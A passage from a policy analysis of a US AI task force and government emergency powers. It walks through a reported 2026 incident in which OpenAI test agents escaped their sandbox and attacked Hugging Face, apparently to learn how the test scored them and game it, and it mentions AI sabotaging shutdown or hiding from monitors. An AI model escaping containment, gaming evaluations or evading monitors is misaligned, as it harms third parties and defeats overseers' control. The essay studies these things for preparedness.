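The Force most resembles the OWS board without Slaoui and Perna beneath it. Azar and Esper also had other full-time jobs, but they could leave daily decisions to Slaoui and Perna, who worked on nothing else. The Force's leaders each run or help to run a large agency, and no one has announced an equivalent of Perna. The Force does have direct access to the president, an advantage over OWS, whose chairmen sat a level lower and depended partly on a friendship. That access matters most when the president has a decision to make.

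The lack of an outside regulator is harder to fix. KIOS's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) notes that Congress has not passed a law broadly regulating AI, so no agency can refuse to authorize a model the way the FDA could refuse a vaccine. Of the four leaders' agencies, the FTC comes closest to regulating these companies, but its chairman helps lead the Force. Hahn, by contrast, had tried to keep the FDA out of OWS's decisions.

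### What supporters and critics think

Clayton supports the Force because "the risk of not being first is high" and a rival with better AI would be the greater danger. He told CNBC in September that a pause was not a good strategy while other countries continued to develop the technology. His argument is strong when the threat is a hostile state, but much weaker when the threat is an American company losing control of its own system, which American leadership would not prevent and competitive pressure might make more likely.

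Townhall, which supports the Force, argues that it can confront threats to Americans without overregulation. It also argues that fears of rogue AI are often based more on science fiction than on the technology, but the July breach makes that claim hard to defend. Clayton expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. However, both agencies can compel financial firms to act because Congress gave them that power.

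The Force's outside participants include David Sacks, the previous AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Sacks has backed the idea of a slowdown but thinks companies should arrange it themselves, and wrote that their leaders should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". His role raises the same question as Slaoui's contract, because an outside participant may face weaker ethics rules than an employee.

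Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or serve as public relations. Some influential Republican senators did not know of the plan before the announcement, according to Politico. Azar, by contrast, had kept senior appropriators in both parties informed about Warp Speed.

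Trahan's objection would also have applied to OWS, but Congress had at least funded that work and told GAO to audit it. Nobody has reported a similar arrangement for the Force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate the technology companies' conduct. Those majorities could also try to attach audit and reporting duties to any money the Force requests, but they would have little leverage if it requests none.

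## Could a joint command run an AI emergency response?

The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to write its report, but a government might have only hours to act in an AI emergency, a fast-moving event in which an AI system causes or threatens serious harm. The best evidence on how such an event unfolds comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face.

### The July break-in, day by day

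OpenAI had given hard cybersecurity problems to a large group of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, entering several other services along the way. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) dates the main attack to 8–13 July and reports that about 700 agents took part. METR and Redwood Research, two research organizations that studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored their answers so that they could fool it.

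Hugging Face contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. Staff found evidence on 20 July that the company's agents were responsible, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

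OpenAI missed several of the agents' warning signs in the weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and later conceded that some could have prompted a faster response.

Until 20 July, the evidence of who was responsible was inside OpenAI, which had not recognized it. No official could have ordered OpenAI to stop during the attack, because nobody knew it was responsible. A legal duty to report incidents would not have helped either, since companies can report only what they have noticed.

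### The same event with three developers and a power company

Suppose three AI developers, Aspen, Hazel and Rowan, are testing agents of similar ability. On a Friday evening, a hospital group, a regional electricity company and a payments firm all find intruders in their systems. The intruders are AI agents that used a flaw in software thousands of other organizations also run. Aspen discovers within a day that its agents are responsible and stops them. Hazel cannot tell whether its agents took part. Rowan denies involvement and refuses to interrupt a test that it must finish before a product launch.

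| Stage | Task | Who holds the knowledge or power | Would a joint command speed it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hours | Detect the attack | Victims see the intrusion, and developers hold the records | Somewhat, by matching victims' reports |
| First hours | Judge how severe it is | Developers, outside AI experts, the FBI and cybersecurity officials | Yes, if it has named the experts beforehand |
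| First hours | Order a halt | Each developer, for its own systems | Hardly, without a new law |
| First hours | Protect likely targets | The companies that run them | A little, through faster warnings |
| First weeks | Distribute fixes | Software makers write them, and thousands of organizations install them | Yes |
| First weeks | Tell the public | Victims, developers and several agencies | Yes, if developers share their evidence |
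| First months | Pay for repairs and better defences | Congress and the departments | Yes, much as in 2020 |
| First months | Decide when testing may resume | Each developer | No, without a new law |

### The first hours

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) divides a government's task into detection, escalation and response. Escalation means that an official who receives a worrying report understands it and gets it to someone senior. The paper says this could fail if a junior official does not know whom to tell, or if a senior one does not know enough about AI to see the danger.

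Both could happen on that Friday. The hospital group calls the FBI, the electricity company reports to the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the payments firm calls the Treasury. Each report looks like an ordinary intrusion to the agency that receives it. A joint command with one duty desk could notice that the three reports match, which might save a day.

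For a system that is escaping control, Wasil and colleagues list three steps for the first 48 hours: halt its development, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. Only the last is the kind of coordination problem OWS solved. Securing the weights depends on what the developer built beforehand. If the agents have already copied a model to rented computers elsewhere, halting the developer's test will not stop the copy.

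Aspen has already stopped. Hazel might agree to a pause if someone helped it search its records, which is skilled work that a command could arrange. Rowan would be the hardest to halt. Officials could ask the company that rents computing power to Rowan to cut it off, and that company might agree, but it would risk a lawsuit from a large customer based only on a suspicion.

The command's ordinary pace would also be too slow. The OWS board made decisions weekly, and the main attack on Hugging Face lasted only six days. Sources told Bloomberg that the models had done in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The people on duty would need authority to act without waiting for the board.

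### The first weeks

By the second week the main task is to repair the software flaw wherever it exists. The Treasury's Gold Eagle clearinghouse already brings companies and agencies together to find and patch such flaws quickly. Its work depends on a 2015 law that gives companies legal protection when they share information about threats, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

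That law lapsed briefly during the government shutdown in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the groups want it renewed until 2035, but that the current extension ends on 11 December 2026. If the emergency came during a lapse, the hospital group's lawyers might reasonably advise it to share nothing until they had reviewed the risk. A joint command could not remove that risk by itself.

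Writing the fix may take days, but installing it could take much longer because hospitals and small water utilities have few security staff and can't just switch off the systems they depend on. The vaccine rollout was similarly slow in December 2020, when federal command ended at the delivery address and money for the people giving injections came late. A joint command could do better by paying for installation teams at the same time as the fix.

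A joint command could also correct the public record faster. In July, five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's admission. With three developers giving different accounts, a command that held all their records could say which systems were still dangerous, but if it had only Rowan's denial, its statement would be no more reliable than that denial.

### The first months

The work now starts to resemble Operation Warp Speed's in 2020. The government must fund tools to detect escaped agents, replacements for vulnerable equipment, and an investigation of what happened. Companies would want most of these contracts, so money and good organization would speed up the work.

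METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis of the July attack about five weeks after OpenAI took responsibility. They could do so because OpenAI invited them in and gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts. They studied only 7–13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to cover. Rowan would not invite outside investigators in, and without its records officials could not judge whether its next test was safe.

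### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act, which let OWS put vaccine makers' orders first, is the emergency law that officials have most often considered for AI.

**Disclosure** has the clearest precedent. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which covers information-gathering, to make developers report their training activities, safety-test results and information about their model weights, according to an analysis by law professor Alan Rozenshtein excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026). Three months after the order, companies were about to start reporting their safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). President Trump repealed the order at the start of his second term.

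A president could probably restore the duty by another order while the Act remains in force, but three months is too long to wait in an emergency. The old duty also had gaps. Wasil and colleagues pointed out that it did not require companies to test anything, or to report dangerous capabilities they discovered outside formal safety tests.

Agencies ordinarily use the Act to get **priority service**. An agency could place a rated order with a cloud company for computing power to test fixes, or with a security firm for its specialists' time. The Act excludes contracts of employment, so officials could not use it to draft individual engineers.

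**A halt** is hard to justify under the Act. A rating requires a company to fill the government's order first, but it does not forbid the company's other work. Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, and a determined lawyer might argue that he could allocate Rowan's rented computers to the defenders, which would also stop the test. Rowan would go to court, and its chances would be good enough that officials could not count on the order holding through the weekend.

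### The threat against Anthropic

The government has come closest to using Title I on an AI developer in February 2026, but with the opposite aim. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to allow unrestricted military use of its technology or lose its contract, and officials also threatened to invoke the Act. Anthropic objected to the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, while the Pentagon said it had no interest in either.

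Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, said in AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that no administration had used the law to make a company supply something the company considered unsafe. Rozenshtein thought the legality depended on what the government demanded. He considered it contested whether the government could demand the same model under looser contract terms. Requiring Anthropic to retrain the model without its safeguards would be a more extreme demand.

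No court settled these questions that week. Anthropic refused, and that Friday night Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic*. The episode shows how little the government's buying power would achieve against Rowan, because the test would continue even if an agency stopped being a customer.

### Other powers, and a bill to fill the gap

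Other emergency laws fit no better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions to meet a threat that comes largely from abroad. It could help if a foreign state stole a model, but Rowan is an American company. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities in a war or threat of war, but that would cut off the hospitals along with the agents. Prosecutors could seek a warrant for Rowan's records, but they would first need evidence linking Rowan to the attack, and the best source of that evidence is the records themselves.

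Days after OpenAI took responsibility, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed giving the government direct power to order a halt. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep the technical means to slow, restrict or shut down their systems. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the homeland security secretary could issue an emergency order after certain events, such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct. The order would have to be proportionate. The developer would carry it out, and officials could check compliance afterwards through audits and inspections.

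A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and 25 days at the maximum fine would cost the smallest of them a year of that revenue. A company earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it might choose to pay the fines for a week or two if a major launch depended on the test.

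The bill might also not cover the kind of system that caused the July attack. According to Anadolu, it covers only companies that offer the system to outside users. An internal research prototype led the attack on Hugging Face, alongside a model that OpenAI released later. The bill would probably cover OpenAI because of its products, but it is unclear whether an order could apply to a prototype with no outside users.

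Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against cyber intrusions. The July dates support him, because the main attack had ended a week before anyone knew whom to give orders to. He also feared that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. His argument about speed is weaker for a developer like Rowan, whose test is still running when officials begin to suspect it. In that case, the bill would create a power that no agency clearly has now. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

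### Which features of Operation Warp Speed carry over

In 2020, Operation Warp Speed (OWS) paid willing companies to make a defined product over several months. In an AI emergency, the government may have to make an unwilling company stop within hours, using evidence that the company holds. Such an emergency is important, urgent and needs unusual coordination, but officials cannot specify the product in advance. The features of OWS that depended on contracts with willing suppliers therefore apply only to the defensive part of the work.

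| Feature in 2020 | In the invented emergency | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to companies that wanted the work | Security firms want it, but Rowan wants to keep testing | Only for defence |
| One product and one deadline | Several tasks, with no clear point at which the danger has ended | No |
| Money committed before results | Payment for fixes and installation teams before anyone knows which will work | Yes |
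| Parallel bets | Several teams working on the same flaw by different methods | Yes |
| Pooled contracting staff | Defense Department buyers signing contracts for CISA | Yes, with advance agreement |
| Priority ratings | First claim on computing power and security firms' time | Probably |
| Full-time scientific and operational chiefs | An AI security expert and an experienced incident commander | Yes |
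| An outside regulator | No agency licenses AI models | No |

Contracting can move fast enough, as HHS showed in 2020 when it signed a same-day contract with the American Red Cross. CISA could hire a security firm the same way if someone had already chosen the firm and written the standard terms. Otherwise officials would risk another rushed order like the one for New York's unused field hospital.

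Early funding would also cost much less in an AI emergency, where testing three possible fixes at once might cost a few million dollars. OWS paid a billion or more for each vaccine. The government could afford to lose most of the few million, as long as the teams did not all rely on the same flawed diagnosis.

### When every step has to work

OWS needed only one of its six vaccines to succeed, but an AI emergency response needs every step in a series to succeed, so each step that could fail lowers its odds.

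Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose a way to find out which steps a government must be ready to take. Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and prepare for the worst-ranked. Mengesha and colleagues think this fails for AI because experts disagree so widely about what will happen. Their method starts from nearly 30 varied scenarios and asks the same questions of each government capability, such as cutting off a deployed model:

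1. Does the scenario create a need for it?
2. Could a competent government improvise it in time?
3. Would the response fail without it?
4. How much would it help, and how much harm would using it cause?

They tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities they had listed, using scenarios that covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over an AI system and the concentration of power. The raters judged that 12 of the 13 were indispensable in some loss-of-control scenarios, and that a government could generally improvise only one of the 13.

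Suppose a response needs 12 steps and each has an independent 90 percent chance of working. The chance that all of them work is 0.9^12, or about 28 percent. With 98 percent for each step, it is about 78 percent. Parallel efforts can improve the odds if they strengthen the weakest steps. If two independent teams each have a 70 percent chance of producing a working fix, the chance that at least one succeeds is 91 percent. But even ten teams working on the fix would not make up for the command lacking the power to halt Rowan.

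The pilot was small, with at most two ratings for each capability. The researchers did the rating themselves and consider the results tentative. Real steps are also not fully independent, and not all of them are strictly necessary. But the calculation shows why a command that is excellent at most of the tasks could still fail.

### The case for a command

The best reason to have a joint command is that there are several developers. Aspen, Hazel and Rowan compete with one another, and each can see only its own agents. Hazel would not send its records to Rowan, but it might send them to a government body that promised to protect them. Someone has to compare the records, and nobody is clearly responsible for that now.

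A joint command would also take little to prepare. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and checking which contacts with AI companies and allied regulators already exist. In their pilot, mobilizing institutions, which is roughly what a joint command does, rated at or near the top under most of the strategies a government might choose. Officials could therefore start before they agreed on which AI danger was most likely. Wasil and colleagues call for an AI preparedness office, agreements between agencies, regular drills and a hotline whose staff can recognize an AI emergency.

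They also propose placing government auditors inside the leading AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. This would do more to address the July failure than any change to the command. OpenAI's staff overlooked warning signs in their company's systems. An auditor with access to the same records and no stake in the test might have raised the alarm, but could also have missed the signs because the records were vast. A command with its own people at all three developers would at least know whom to ask about Rowan on Friday night.

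### The case against, and the danger of concentrated power

One objection is that coordination rarely decides the outcome. Mengesha and colleagues counted the scenarios in which each capability would change the course of a crisis. Mobilizing institutions did so in 4 percent of scenarios, and containing a deployed system did so in 32 percent, the highest share. If that is roughly right, a command that could not order a halt would help in many emergencies but rarely decide the outcome. Hugging Face also contained the July attack without a command to direct it, though it faced one developer's agents and had no power grid to protect.

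A power to order a halt is the obvious remedy, but officials could use it to stop a competitor of a favoured company as well as a dangerous system, or threaten a shutdown to extract unrelated concessions. The Defense Production Act gives reason to worry about this. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy. In October 2026 the Trump administration planned to use money under the Act to raise fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

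In November the *Washington Post* reported that Hegseth and his deputy had considered invoking the Act to press Nvidia, the chip designer, to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* relays the report and a Pentagon official's denial that anyone had proposed this. The law does not let a president choose a company's executives, but by the *Washington Post*'s account the idea was to use it as leverage, because the government could force Nvidia to shift production to less profitable military work. The report is disputed, but the threat against Anthropic in February was public.

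Such threats would make a command less effective as well as more dangerous. In the first hours, it would rely on companies to volunteer evidence against themselves. Hazel's lawyers would hesitate to send records to a body whose leaders had threatened to remove another developer's safeguards, so a command strong enough to compel Rowan might learn less from Hazel.

The power to halt could belong to an official outside the command, much as the FDA's decisions stayed outside OWS. The Kill Switch bill would do this in part. Homeland Security would order the halt and the developer would carry it out, so officials would get no direct access to the company's servers. But the secretary would have to consult the director of national intelligence. The current director, Jay Clayton, also leads the Super Intelligence Force and opposes a pause in AI development, so his advice might lead the secretary to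 act too late rather than too often.

A time limit would reduce the harm from a mistaken or abusive order. OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible about a day after its monitoring alert, so an order that expired after a week unless a judge renewed it would probably give investigators enough time to find out whether they had stopped the right company, if it also required the company to hand over its records.
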